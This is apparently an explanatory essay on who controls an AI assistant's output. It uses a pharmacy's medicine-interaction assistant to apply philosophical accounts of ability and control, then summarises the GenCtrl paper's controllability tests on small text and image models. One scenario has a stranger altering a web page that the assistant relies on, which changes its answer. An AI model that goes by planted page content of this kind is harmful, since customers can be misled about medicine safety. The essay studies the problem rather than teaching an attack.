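The philosopher John Campbell uses the idea of a control variable, which is close to specificity. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Adina Roskies's definition of control variables as "parameters which, when changed, lead to systematic changes in other variables of interest". For example, the dial on an oven is a control variable for its temperature. Campbell holds that psychological states, such as intentions, are control variables for what people do. He thinks there are no control variables at the level of the physical brain states that implement those intentions. According to List, these brain states are too fine-grained.

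In List's view, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and has causal control over its actions. Causal control depends on what makes the difference to an action. When List votes by raising his arm, his intention is the cause because without it the arm would have stayed down, and with it the arm would also have gone up in other similar circumstances. According to List, an AI system can be said to have causal control if the best explanation of its actions sometimes involves its representations and goals, rather than always low-level states of the algorithm.

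The pharmacy may still control the model's answer even if the best control variable for that answer is the model's own representation of the two medicines, because the pharmacy's instruction may determine that representation. Similarly, when a manager asks an employee to raise an arm, the employee's intention controls the arm, and the request may well control the intention.

If an instruction affects an output only through an internal state of the system, the instruction's mutual information with the output cannot exceed the state's. This is true even in a perfectly obedient system, so high mutual information between the state and the output is not evidence that people have lost control.

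The important quantity is how much lower the instruction scores than the internal state. Suppose there are four equally likely instructions, and the system's internal state fully determines which of four outputs appears. If the state always matches the instruction, both score 2 bits. If the state is set by the instruction only half the time and otherwise takes one of the four values at random, the state still scores 2 bits, but the instruction scores only about 0.45. The person giving the instruction has then lost most of their influence over the output, even though the internal state determines it as fully as before.

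However, measuring information in bits isn't enough to identify the best control variable. A complete description of every number inside the model carries at least as much information about the output as a description of what the model represents, but most of its detail is irrelevant. It lacks what Woodward calls proportionality, a fit between changes in the cause and changes in the effect without irrelevant detail. Campbell objects to physical states for much the same reason.

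In version C, the assistant's representation of the medicines presumably followed the altered page, so the page was a control variable for the representation. In version B, the model could have represented the medicines as incompatible before the server's error raised the score for "safe". If so, the representation would have failed List's test, because the same state no longer led to the usual answer in otherwise similar circumstances. Neither the pharmacy's instruction nor the model's internal state would have reliably produced the right answer.

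List also considers the objection that many AI systems act only when prompted. He cites Sven Nyholm's argument that such systems don't act independently, because people initiate, supervise and manage what they do. List replies that a system can be on standby, rather like a hibernating animal, and still make choices once a prompt has activated it. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. If the operator only decides whether to launch it, that command determines whether the drone acts but very little about what it does. The command is then closer to the electricity than to a detailed prompt, at least until the operator steps in again.

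### Factors that nobody can set

The mutual-information calculation sets the cause to each of its values in turn, whether or not anyone could do so in practice. In version A, where sampling happened to pick an unlikely token, the question is the same on every try and the random draw decides between "not" and "safe". At a temperature of 1, where "safe" has a probability of about 5%, the draw carries about 0.28 bits of information about the next token. A long answer involves many such draws, which together can determine much of its wording. Anyone who could choose the draws could steer the text token by token among the candidates, but in ordinary use nobody chooses them or the make-up of a batch.

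A draw between two equally likely tokens scores 1 bit. A choice between two equally weighted system prompts also scores 1 bit if each always leads to a different answer. The pharmacy can rewrite its system prompt, but it can't choose which token is drawn. In version C, the entry on the page also determined the answer. The stranger could set that entry but didn't know that this customer would ask. The entry's score would have been the same if the stranger had known.

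## What each party is able to do

Saying that a party can or can't set something is a claim about ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) treats an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. Here, the action is getting the assistant to give the right answer about the two medicines. Philosophers disagree about when someone has an ability, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about whether the pharmacy's customer, the pharmacy and the developer each have this one.

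### Succeeding if one tried

The best-known account of ability is the conditional analysis, which philosophers often trace to David Hume. On this account, someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Most people would write their name if they tried, but would fail if they tried to jump over a house.

In version D, the developer had a corrected model ready but left the old one running. It was able to switch, because it would have succeeded if it had tried. The pharmacy was able to get the right answer in all four versions, because it could have programmed in a fixed reply to questions about these medicines. The customer tried to get the right answer and failed every time, so on this analysis the customer was never able to get it.

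That seems wrong for version A, where the customer would most likely have got the right answer by asking again. A good golfer who misses an easy putt raises the same problem, because she tried and failed but presumably had the ability. Defenders of the analysis can reply by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A general ability is what someone can do across a range of circumstances, whether or not those circumstances hold now. A specific ability is what they can do here and now. A tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when at the service line with a racket and ball. If the conditional analysis covers only specific abilities, the golfer couldn't make that putt on that occasion, though she can make putts like it. The customer in version A likewise had a general ability to get right answers but not the specific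 one.

A person can also have a specific ability without the general one. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, imagines a child who can't work most lighters but is holding one that is very easy to use. Many users of AI products are probably in a similar position. A customer who couldn't get a useful answer from a bare model may get one from the pharmacy's assistant, because the pharmacy's system prompt supplies most of the instructions the model needs.

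People who can't try are a harder problem for the conditional analysis. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets when he had a pathological aversion to them. He would take one if he chose to, but the aversion stops him from choosing to. The analysis implies that he is able to take a sweet, which seems false. Jaster discusses a similar case, a patient in a coma. If the patient tried to raise her arm, she would be awake, so her arm would go up, but she can't raise it now.

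Companies can be in this position too. Suppose a small developer has nobody on call at night. If it tried to replace a faulty model at 3 a.m., it would succeed, since trying would mean that an engineer was at work. But none is, and a customer who needs an answer at that hour would hardly agree that the developer is able to fix the fault. The developer in version D has no such excuse. It just didn't act, and as Jaster points out, we normally say that a swimmer who doesn't feel like swimming could have swum.

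### Abilities that something blocks

Some philosophers, including Michael Fara, compare abilities with dispositions such as fragility. Styrofoam packaging can mask a crystal glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking when struck, but the glass is still fragile. Fara holds that someone has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if they have the disposition to do A when they try to in those circumstances. On this view, a gust of wind that spoils a golfer's putt doesn't take away her ability.

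The misconfigured server in version B seems to act much like the packaging. The pharmacy still has the same model and instructions, which usually lead to the right answer. So the pharmacy and its customer keep their ability to get right answers, even while the server prevents them from using it. If the developer runs the server, the developer can also remove the mask.

The philosopher Randolph Clarke objects that this isn't the ability people care about. If an obstacle would stop me from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then it isn't up to me whether I use my capacity. This describes the pharmacy in version B well. Fara's defenders can answer that they are describing general ability, but then they explain little about what the pharmacy could do for this particular customer. Vetter and Jaster (2017) also argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that such accounts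 share some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

Kadri Vihvelin, another defender of the dispositional approach, has terms for both sides of this dispute. According to a review of Vihvelin's book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, people have a narrow ability if they have the necessary skills and the physical and psychological capacity to use them. They have a wide ability if they also have the means and opportunity, and nothing external prevents them from acting. A cyclist who breaks both legs keeps the skill of riding but loses the narrow ability. A healthy cyclist with no bicycle nearby has the narrow ability but not the wide one. The political theorist Peter Morriss similarly distinguishes ability from what he calls ableness, which also requires the right circumstances.

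Two pharmacies with equally skilled staff have the same narrow ability to run an assistant. If only one of them has its requests sent to a faulty server, they differ in wide ability, or ableness. What counts as external is less clear for a company than for a cyclist. A server fault is perhaps more like a cyclist's broken leg for a developer that runs its own servers, but more like the lack of a bicycle for the pharmacy, which rents them.

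Even a lasting ability can depend on something outside the person who has it. A tenant with a key loses the ability to open a door if the landlord changes the lock, though neither the tenant nor the key has changed. Jaster gives other examples, such as the ability to baptise, which depends on social practices, and the ability to impress John, which depends a great deal on John. Jaster still counts these as general abilities because the features they depend on are stable. Most of the stable features that abilities depend on are internal to the person, but some are not.

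Most of what an operator can do to an output depends on what another party allows. Operators that moved to Claude Opus 5 lost the ability to set a custom temperature because Anthropic stopped accepting custom temperatures with that model. The customer similarly depends on the pharmacy, which can withdraw its assistant at any time. The developer's abilities depend less on the other two parties, although it may still need a host's computers.

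### Lucky success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two counterexamples, from Anthony Kenny, to the view that an ability is just a kind of possibility, so that someone is able to do whatever they do in at least one possible situation that fits the relevant facts. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Someone who draws from a face-down pack can pick a card that is either red or black, but can't pick either color on request.

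Suppose an image model ignores instructions about which way an animal should face. A user who asks for a cat may get one facing left or right, but can't choose which. Similarly, the customer in version B still had about a 27% chance of getting the right answer at a temperature of 1. The right answer was therefore possible, but few people would say that the customer was able to get it.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, revise the conditional analysis to deal with cases like these. They propose that someone can do $\varphi$ if some action $A$, from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions practically available to them, would bring it about:

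$$S \text{ can do } \varphi \iff \text{for some } A \in \mathcal{A},\ S \text{ would do } \varphi \text{ if } S \text{ tried to do } A$$

No action available to a five-year-old throwing darts would guarantee a bullseye, so it isn't clearly true that she can hit one.

What someone is able to do depends largely on which actions are practically available to them. Mandelkern and colleagues normally count an action as available for a purpose only if the person could reasonably choose it for that purpose, which requires knowing that it would work. In their example, a plane is falling and its console has a hundred buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the rest ignite the fuel. Lizzie can press any button, but she doesn't know which is the right one, so she shouldn't tell the crew that she can turn on the autopilot. Mandelkern and colleagues also allow a more objective reading that takes all the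 facts into account, so a bystander who knows that the seventh button is the right one could truly say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot.

AI users are often in Lizzie's position. In version C, where a stranger had altered the page, the customer might have got the right answer by asking the assistant to check a second source. The customer had no reason to think of this, so they count as able to get it only on the objective reading. The pharmacy could have told the assistant to check two sources as a routine precaution, without knowing about the edit. The developer in version D knew about the mistake and the remedy, so it was able to act whichever reading is used.

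A pharmacy that lowers the temperature in version B resembles another of the paper's examples, a man in a lift whose basement and first-floor buttons have been swapped.

The revised account has its own difficulties. Mandelkern and colleagues respond to Lehrer's case by saying that taking a sweet isn't practically available to someone with the aversion, because it wouldn't be reasonable for them to choose it. Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that they don't escape the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the account incomplete because it doesn't explain what makes an action available to one person and not another. This seems a serious gap in a definition of ability, but it matters less when someone is investigating a wrong answer, because they can find out what the pharmacy and the developer knew, and when.

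Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, now argues that trying and succeeding, even by luck, is enough for a specific ability, though not for a general one. Suppose the five-year-old hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. The chance that she will be able to hit it on her next throw seems obviously to be 0.1%. If ability required real control over the throw, the chance would be zero, because she certainly doesn't have that control. The evidence for the 0.1% answer is Mandelkern's own judgement and informal polling.

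*Ability, control, and chance* offers a compromise by distinguishing a weak sense of "ability" from a strong one. Only the strong sense requires control, and that control depends on what the person knows. The hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye was able to hit it only in the weak sense. This account is probably better, since a pharmacy that asks whether its assistant can answer questions about medicines wants to know more than whether it might get one right.

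### Ability as a rate of success

Jaster makes reliability part of the definition. Someone has the ability to do something if and only if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. In simplified form, what matters is the rate

$$\frac{\text{relevant situations in which they intend to do it and do it}}{\text{relevant situations in which they intend to do it}}$$

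A party may be able to do things it has never done. For example, someone who has never struck a match can still have the ability to light one. A party's track record covers only what has happened, so it is only evidence of how the party would do in other situations.

Jaster's account gives a simple explanation of why people who can't try to do something lack the ability to do it. If we hold fixed that a patient is in a coma, there are no situations in which she intends to raise her arm, so there are none in which she succeeds. For the same reason, a developer with nobody on call at 3 a.m. lacks the ability to fix its model then.

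Ability measured as a rate also comes in degrees. In version A, the assistant gives the right answer about 95% of the time at a temperature of 1, and the pharmacy can raise this to about 99.8% by lowering the temperature to 0.5. Suppose that 2% of requests go to the misconfigured server from version B. Lowering the temperature still raises the overall rate of right answers, from 93.9% to 98.0%, but on the faulty server the rate falls from 27% to 12%. The change therefore makes the pharmacy better at getting right answers but makes the few customers whose requests go to that server worse at it.

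Jaster also counts the quality of a performance, and whether the best or worst performances matter more depends on the purpose. People may judge a pianist by her best performance, but an emergency doctor by her worst results. A pharmacy should perhaps judge its assistant more like the doctor, since one dangerous answer can outweigh many good ones.

People can exercise some abilities only when they don't intend to, which is a problem for the simple version of Jaster's definition. Mandelkern and colleagues give the example of breathing normally, which people fail to do when they concentrate on it. Similarly, a user who wants to know which medicine an assistant would recommend unprompted can't find out by naming one in the question. Jaster therefore allows the relevant intention to be an intention to do something else, as long as the action counts as a success in response to it.

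A larger difficulty is that the definition does not specify which situations are relevant or what proportion of them is enough. In Jaster's view, both depend on the context in which someone says a person is able to do something.

### Which situations count

Suppose a user wants a particular kind of answer, such as a summary in exactly three sentences. When the service is up, the user gets one in 90% of attempts. The service is up 99% of the time, and nobody gets anything from it when it is down. Over all situations, the user's success rate is

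$$0.99 \times 0.90 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.891$$

| What is held fixed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about whether the service is up | 89.1% |
| The service is up | 90% |
| The service is down | 0% |

During an outage, two people may agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the user can get three-sentence summaries. The one who says yes may be wondering whether the user knows how to write a prompt, while the one who says no needs a summary in the next ten minutes. Even without an outage, they could disagree because they count different hours. If a rate of 90% is sufficient, the user reaches it when only working hours are counted but falls just short when all hours are.

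The accounts of ability offer different ways to choose the situations:

- On the conditional analysis, what matters is the situation most like the actual one in which the user tries. During an outage the service is down in that situation too, so the user can't get a summary. When the service is up, the analysis gives no clear verdict, because the user might succeed or fail.
- Fara's definition has a place for the circumstances, so the user has the ability "when the service is up". It doesn't settle which circumstances someone has in mind when they just say "can".
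- Vihvelin's narrow ability sets the outage aside, and wide ability includes it.
- For general abilities, Mandelkern and colleagues count normal situations, and what is normal depends on the action. When we say that George can make great ratatouille, we think only of situations in which he has the ingredients. By the same reasoning, we would leave out the outages and get 90%.
- Jaster's account can produce any of the three figures. For a general ability we hold fixed the user's stable features, and for a specific ability we also hold fixed some or all of the present circumstances.

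Context determines which of the three success rates the word "can" refers to, much as Mackie's causal field does for the word "cause", but the rates themselves are the same whoever is speaking. This responds to a worry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, if the choice is left to context, whether someone has an ability will depend on who is talking about it. Anyone who wants to avoid the dispute can state the conditions along with the rate.

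Some choices are still better than others for a given purpose. For example, an operator that advertises an assistant as available for emergencies at any hour shouldn't leave out the hours when it is down.

Users can reduce some failures by retrying. If attempts are independent, a user who makes up to three while the service is up will succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. Outages that last through all three attempts lower the overall success rate to 98.9%. Only the host can reduce outages, which cause about nine in ten of the remaining failures. Retrying also may not help much with a faulty server if the user's later requests keep going to it, as they tended to in 2025.

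### Fifty attempts at an image

Alfred Mele distinguishes being able to do something from being able to do it intentionally. In what he calls the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they actually do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. But they weren't able to roll it intentionally, because that takes some control over the result, though how much is contentious.

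Suppose a user wants a picture of a lighthouse in a storm with a single lit window. The image model handles such details badly, so each attempt has only a 2% chance of getting the window right. The user keeps sending the same prompt, and the fiftieth picture is what they wanted. They were able to produce it in Mele's simple sense, but they seem no more able to produce it intentionally than to roll a six intentionally with a fair die.

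But the user did more than roll a die. They looked at 49 pictures, rejected them all, and stopped when they saw the right one. Selecting among results is itself an exercise of ability, and it can turn an unreliable process into a reliable one. If Kenny's card player may look at each card, put it back and draw again, he has a 99.9% chance of finding a red one within ten draws. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

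$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, this gives about 64% for 50 attempts and 95% for 150. On Jaster's account, a user who is prepared to make 150 attempts may well have the ability to get such a picture, even though no single attempt is likely to produce it. (Whether this also makes them its author is a question for copyright law.)

The reply is good, but selection has limits. If the model never draws a single lit window, $p$ is zero and no number of attempts will help. The user also chooses much less than the picture contains. Choosing one picture out of fifty contributes at most $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, which is less than six yes-or-no decisions. The user wanted the lit window from the start, but probably had no view on the shape of most of the waves. If they had instead decided they wanted a lit window only when they saw one, what they did intentionally would have been to find a picture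 they liked.

Selection also requires someone who can recognise a good result. The user can see whether a window is lit, but the pharmacy's customer doesn't know enough about the medicines to tell which answer is right. If the customer asks three times and trusts the majority, the chance of ending up with the wrong answer falls from about 5% to under 1% in version A. In version B, it rises from 73% to 82% if all three requests go to the faulty server.

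The pharmacy is better placed to select. It can have its software generate several answers, check them against a list of drug interactions and show the customer only one that passes. The developer can go further and select during training, by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This changes the model's weights, and so can change the odds for everyone who uses it. A user who picks one picture out of fifty does not change the odds for the next attempt, which stay at 2%.

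## What it takes to control an output

Someone can get a result without controlling it. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, describes a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can and hits the first home run of his life. Shepherd concludes that the home run wasn't an exercise of control, although the batter did have some slight control over the swing.

Being able to get an output reliably isn't always enough to control it. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answered every question about two medicines with "not safe together". The pharmacy could reliably get the right answer about any dangerous pair, but it wouldn't control the answer, because it couldn't get a different one about a harmless pair. Control seems to require a choice of outcomes as well as reliability, and definitions of control differ in how much of each they require.

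### Steering, succeeding and setting goals

In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control as the ability to put something into whichever of its normal states one wants it to be in. A driver controls a car, for example, if they can make it turn left, turn right or stop. They don't have to be able to make it fly, because flying isn't one of a car's normal states.

In a later lecture, Dennett (2019) uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causing something isn't the same as controlling it. Someone who fires a cannon causes the ball to land where it does, but can't steer it once it has left the barrel. The pilot of a remote-controlled plane can correct its course until it lands. A customer who sends the pharmacy's assistant one question is more like the gunner. In a longer conversation, the customer is more like the pilot, because each message can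 correct the last answer, but only if the customer notices a mistake.

Shepherd measures control by how often someone succeeds in carrying out a particular intention across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands the dart within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw has to be to count. Shepherd doubts that there is a single figure for Bill's total control over his darts.

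This is close to the account of ability as a rate of success, but Shepherd also cares about how the success came about. A basketball player, Becky, intends to drop the ball through the hoop without touching the rim. One shot hits the back of the rim, bounces oddly off the backboard and falls in. Another comes closer to what she intended but rolls out. Shepherd says she did not show more control in the shot that scored, because the bounce had nothing to do with her skill. In version B, where a misconfigured server made the wrong answer likely, a customer who happened to get the right answer would have been lucky in a similar way.

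Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and success by chance, such as winning a fair lottery. The reliability required depends on the context, and they leave that judgment to whoever sets the goal.

Their definition separates the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person or a company, from the system it uses to achieve the goal, and doesn't mention a thing being controlled. To be in control, the entity has to be able to change its goals as well as set them. The system has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and do it, with enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in the way. If parts of the system have their own goals, those goals have to fit the main one. The pharmacy's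 system includes a model, a server and a web page that other people run, so it can fail in any of these respects even if the pharmacy's staff change nothing.

Some social theorists would reject all these definitions. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only disturb a complex system, not command it, and who recommend shaping the conditions in which it operates. Developers seem to do something similar when they reward some answers in training and not others. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions is a way to control something if it reliably leads to the results someone wants. The reply seems right, but only where the results are reliable, which has to be measured.

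### Enough responses for the disturbances

The requirement to have enough different responses comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby 1956) treats regulation as blocking disturbances. A disturbance could push something important, such as the temperature of a water bath, outside its acceptable range, and a regulator acts to keep it inside.

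Ashby called the number of different states that something can be in its variety. Engineers often measure variety in bits, by taking the logarithm of this number to base 2. His law of requisite variety sets a limit on what a regulator can do. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's principle, gives it as

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

Here $V(E)$ is the variety of the outcomes, $V(D)$ is the variety of the disturbances, and $V(R)$ is the variety of the regulator's responses. $K$ is the variety that the system absorbs passively, the way thick walls even out the temperature of a house.

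Suppose the temperature outside a thin-walled shed can take eight values, each a degree apart, and a heater inside is either off or adds four degrees. The disturbances have a variety of 3 bits and the heater has 1, so the outcomes must have at least 2 bits, or four values. Turning the heater on for the four coldest values limits the shed to four temperatures. To hold the shed at a single temperature, the heater would need eight settings.

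A pharmacy that writes fixed replies has a similar problem, because a hundred medicines make 4,950 possible pairs and each pair needs its own reply. This is presumably why the pharmacy uses a model, which can respond to far more questions than the staff could prepare for. But under Ashby's law, having enough responses is only the minimum a regulator needs, and it doesn't ensure that the model picks the right one.

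The law also assumes that if a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ. An off switch breaks this assumption because the customer sees a blank screen whatever has gone wrong. A pharmacy that wanted only to avoid wrong answers could rely entirely on the switch, but the switch can't help it give right answers.

A regulator needs information as well as responses. One of Ashby's examples is a railway signalman in fog, who knows that there is fog but can't find out where the trains are. The pharmacy in version B is worse off, since it doesn't know that a server is faulty. If it relies on complaints to find out, some customers will have read the wrong answer before it can respond, just as the thermostat in a water bath can't react to a cold flask until the water has started to cool.

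Ashby also describes a regulator that works by veto. It tests only whether the present state is acceptable and, if it isn't, keeps the system changing until it settles in a state that is. A pharmacy that checks the model's answers against a list of drug interactions regulates by veto. The list can be much simpler than the model because it is used only to detect bad answers.

### Who controlled the wrong answer

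Under Dennett's definition, the pharmacy controlled the answer in all four versions because it could have programmed the assistant to give any fixed reply it wanted. The definition doesn't require the pharmacy to know which reply was correct. In version C, the stranger who altered the page could also have produced either answer, but only as long as the pharmacy let the assistant rely on that page.

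On Shepherd's account, control requires an intention. The pharmacy intended to give customers correct answers, and in the earlier example, where 2% of requests went to the faulty server, it succeeded 93.9% of the time at a temperature of 1. So it had a good deal of control over its answers in general, and this customer's wrong answer was one of its failures. The stranger had no intention about this customer's answer, so it is hard to say what intention any control by the stranger would have served.

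Ashby's approach gives the clearest contrast between versions B and D, because the pharmacy in B lacked the information it needed to respond, while the developer in D had both the information and the response. By Dennett's definition the developer controlled the answer, and Shepherd would presumably add that it possessed control without exercising it. (Whether such standby power is enough is a question about how several parties divide control.)

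Chin and colleagues would ask whether the pharmacy reliably achieves its goals, which it could do without controlling the model. If a pharmacist checked every answer before it went out, the pharmacy could control what its customers learn even if the model was poor. Likewise, a customer who could phone the pharmacist could control whether they find out about the medicines, despite having almost no control over the assistant. The definition is therefore a good guide to whether people are getting what they need, but a weaker one to who controls a particular output.

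Dennett's definition requires a range of outcomes to choose from, but it doesn't cover how often the attempt succeeds. Shepherd's measures how often someone succeeds without requiring that range, so a pharmacy whose assistant always replies "not safe" can get a perfect score if that is the only reply the pharmacy intends. An adequate test of control over a particular output has to vary both the result that someone asks for and the circumstances in which they ask.

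### Reachable, controllable and calibrated outputs

Control engineers have tests of this kind for machines, and Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, adapted them to AI models. Their team, from Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, treats a conversation as a process that someone is trying to steer. It begins from a starting state $x_0$, such as an opening message. At each turn the user supplies an input $u$, and the model produces a new state $x_t$, which is its latest reply. A measurement $h$ then turns the reply into a value that can be compared with the request:

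$$y_t = h(x_t)$$

If the user cares about the length of a sentence, for instance, $h$ counts the words.

An outcome is reachable from a starting state if some series of inputs leads to it. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of permitted inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible measurements, the reachable set after $t$ turns is

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t) = \{\,y \in \mathcal{Y} : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = y\,\}$$

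An outcome is controllable if it is reachable from every starting state. Because this is very strict, Cheng and colleagues mostly use a looser version that ignores a small share $\alpha$ of starting states:

$$\mathcal{C}_t^{\alpha} = \{\,y : \Pr_{x_0}[\,y \in \mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)\,] \ge 1-\alpha\,\}$$

They illustrate this with requests for a sentence of 1 to 10 words. A conversation can start empty or with "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey". The model can produce each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three of these four starts, and the three can differ from one length to another. The table shows one way this could happen.

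| Start | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Hi" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Hello" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Hey" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With $\alpha$ at 0.25, all four lengths are controllable, because each is reachable from 75% of the starts. They make up 40% of the ten lengths, a share Cheng and colleagues call coverage. With $\alpha$ at 0, no length is controllable, because each is unreachable from at least one start. A user who always opened with "Hi" would never notice that five-word sentences were possible.

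Even full coverage doesn't mean that people get what they ask for. Suppose a model responds to a request for $n$ words with $11-n$ words. It can produce every length from 1 to 10, but someone who asks for two words gets nine. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure calibration, which is how closely the result follows the request. They use correlations, which show whether higher requests lead to higher results, and the average size of the error. This model has a correlation of −1 and an average error of five words. A user could still learn to control it perfectly, for example by asking for nine words to get two.

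A model that ignores the request and picks a length at random is much worse, but it can also have full coverage. If each length comes up a tenth of the time, a tester who sends enough requests will see them all. Judged by coverage alone, length would then count as controllable even though nobody can steer it, just as Kenny's card player can draw a red card but can't choose to. This is a serious weakness in coverage as a measure of control, so the calibration figures are at least as important.

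### How many requests a test needs

A tester can't try every possible input, so Cheng and colleagues worked out how many random samples are enough. They sort the possible outcomes into $N$ bins and ignore any outcome with a probability below $p$. To have a chance of at least $1-\delta$ of seeing every other reachable outcome from one starting state, the tester needs

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

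samples. The reasoning is fairly simple. An outcome with probability $p$ fails to appear in $m$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such outcomes, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$, and the tester increases $m$ until this is no more than $\delta$. With 10 bins and both $\delta$ and $p$ at 0.05, that takes 104 samples.

Starting states need sampling too. The tester finds the reachable set from each of $k$ starting states and keeps only the outcomes that appear in all of them. An outcome that isn't really controllable might survive because the tester happened to pick favourable starts. To keep the total weight of such mistakes below $\epsilon$, with a failure rate of $\delta_C$, the tester needs

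$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

starting states. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta_C$ at 0.05 and $\alpha$ at 0.1, this comes to 57.

Multiplying 57 by 104 gives 5,928 samples, but that isn't enough for 95% confidence in the final result. Each of the 57 reachable sets has its own 5% chance of being incomplete. The guaranteed confidence is

$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95 \times 0.95^{57} \approx 0.05$$

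where $\delta_R$ is the allowance for error in each reachable set. A guarantee of 5% is almost worthless. Fortunately, the remedy is cheap. If the tester reduces $\delta_R$ to 0.00095, the number of samples per starting state rises only from 104 to 181, and the overall confidence rises to about 90%. The software that Cheng and colleagues released chooses these allowances automatically, so as to reach the desired confidence with the fewest samples.

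The mathematics applies to any model, and the tester doesn't need to see inside it. So the pharmacy could run such a test itself, perhaps with only two bins, for safe and unsafe answers. With $\delta$ and $p$ at 0.05, it would need 72 samples per starting state. But the test would ignore any outcome that happens less than 5% of the time, and a pharmacy can't ignore a dangerous answer that reaches one customer in fifty. To catch outcomes as rare as one in a thousand, it would need about 3,700 samples per starting state.

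The result also holds only for the inputs, starting states and measurement the tester chose. A pharmacy that tested its assistant with politely worded questions would have no guarantee about its answers to customers who write in a hurry or in another language.

### Tests on text and images

Cheng and colleagues first asked a model to write a short story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. Another program scored each story. If the score was off, the tester told the model the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation lasted up to five turns.

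The tests used SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, small models with three or four billion weights that anyone can download. A model counted as fully controllable if every formality level could be reached, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of the opening messages. Without examples in the first request, none of the models met this standard within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal writing. When the request included five examples with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B met the standard by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

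Qwen3-4B also followed the requests most closely, with a typical error of 0.09. It seems to have done this by copying the example nearest to the requested level and changing a few words. When the tester asked for about 26% formality, its output was a complaint about being tired of the weather, much like a 25% example about being tired.

The models often overshot the requested level even after the tester gave them feedback on exactly how far off they were. Examples expanded the controllable set more than four extra turns of feedback did for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but less for SmolLM3-3B. A user therefore can't safely assume that a technique that works on one model will work on another.

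The models' rankings also changed from task to task. The table gives coverage with five examples in the first request.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Partial | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Below Gemma3-4B | Below Gemma3-4B | 80% |
| An even or an odd number | Partial | 100% | Partial |

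Qwen3-4B did best on formality and worst on word length, where it tended to use stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it wasn't controllable on that task. A model can have good average accuracy even if a few opening messages make one of the two answers unreachable.

Images were harder to control. Cheng and colleagues asked image models to draw between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, and tested 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, generally drew more objects when asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9, but it was typically off by about 3.5 objects. When asked to put one object in a corner or in the centre, the models tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s could place an object in any of the positions, but often not in the one requested.

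When asked for a specific colour saturation, FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, behaved much like the random model described above. Both produced images at every level of saturation, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. Measured by coverage alone, both models would count as fully controllable, even though users had almost no control over saturation.

All the text models in these tests were small. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and found that coverage rose with size on formality, text length and word length. Commercial assistants generally run on much larger and newer models, so they would probably do better on tasks like these. But on formality, most of the improvement in calibration was among the smaller models. Without examples, the 14-billion model still had an average error of about 0.25, compared with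 the 0.33 that would be expected from choosing levels at random.

### When the operator and the user disagree

In these experiments, each model received instructions from one person at a time. An operator has to know whether its system prompt will still work when a user's request conflicts with it. If the pharmacy's prompt forbids advice on doses and a customer insists on getting it, the model can't satisfy both.

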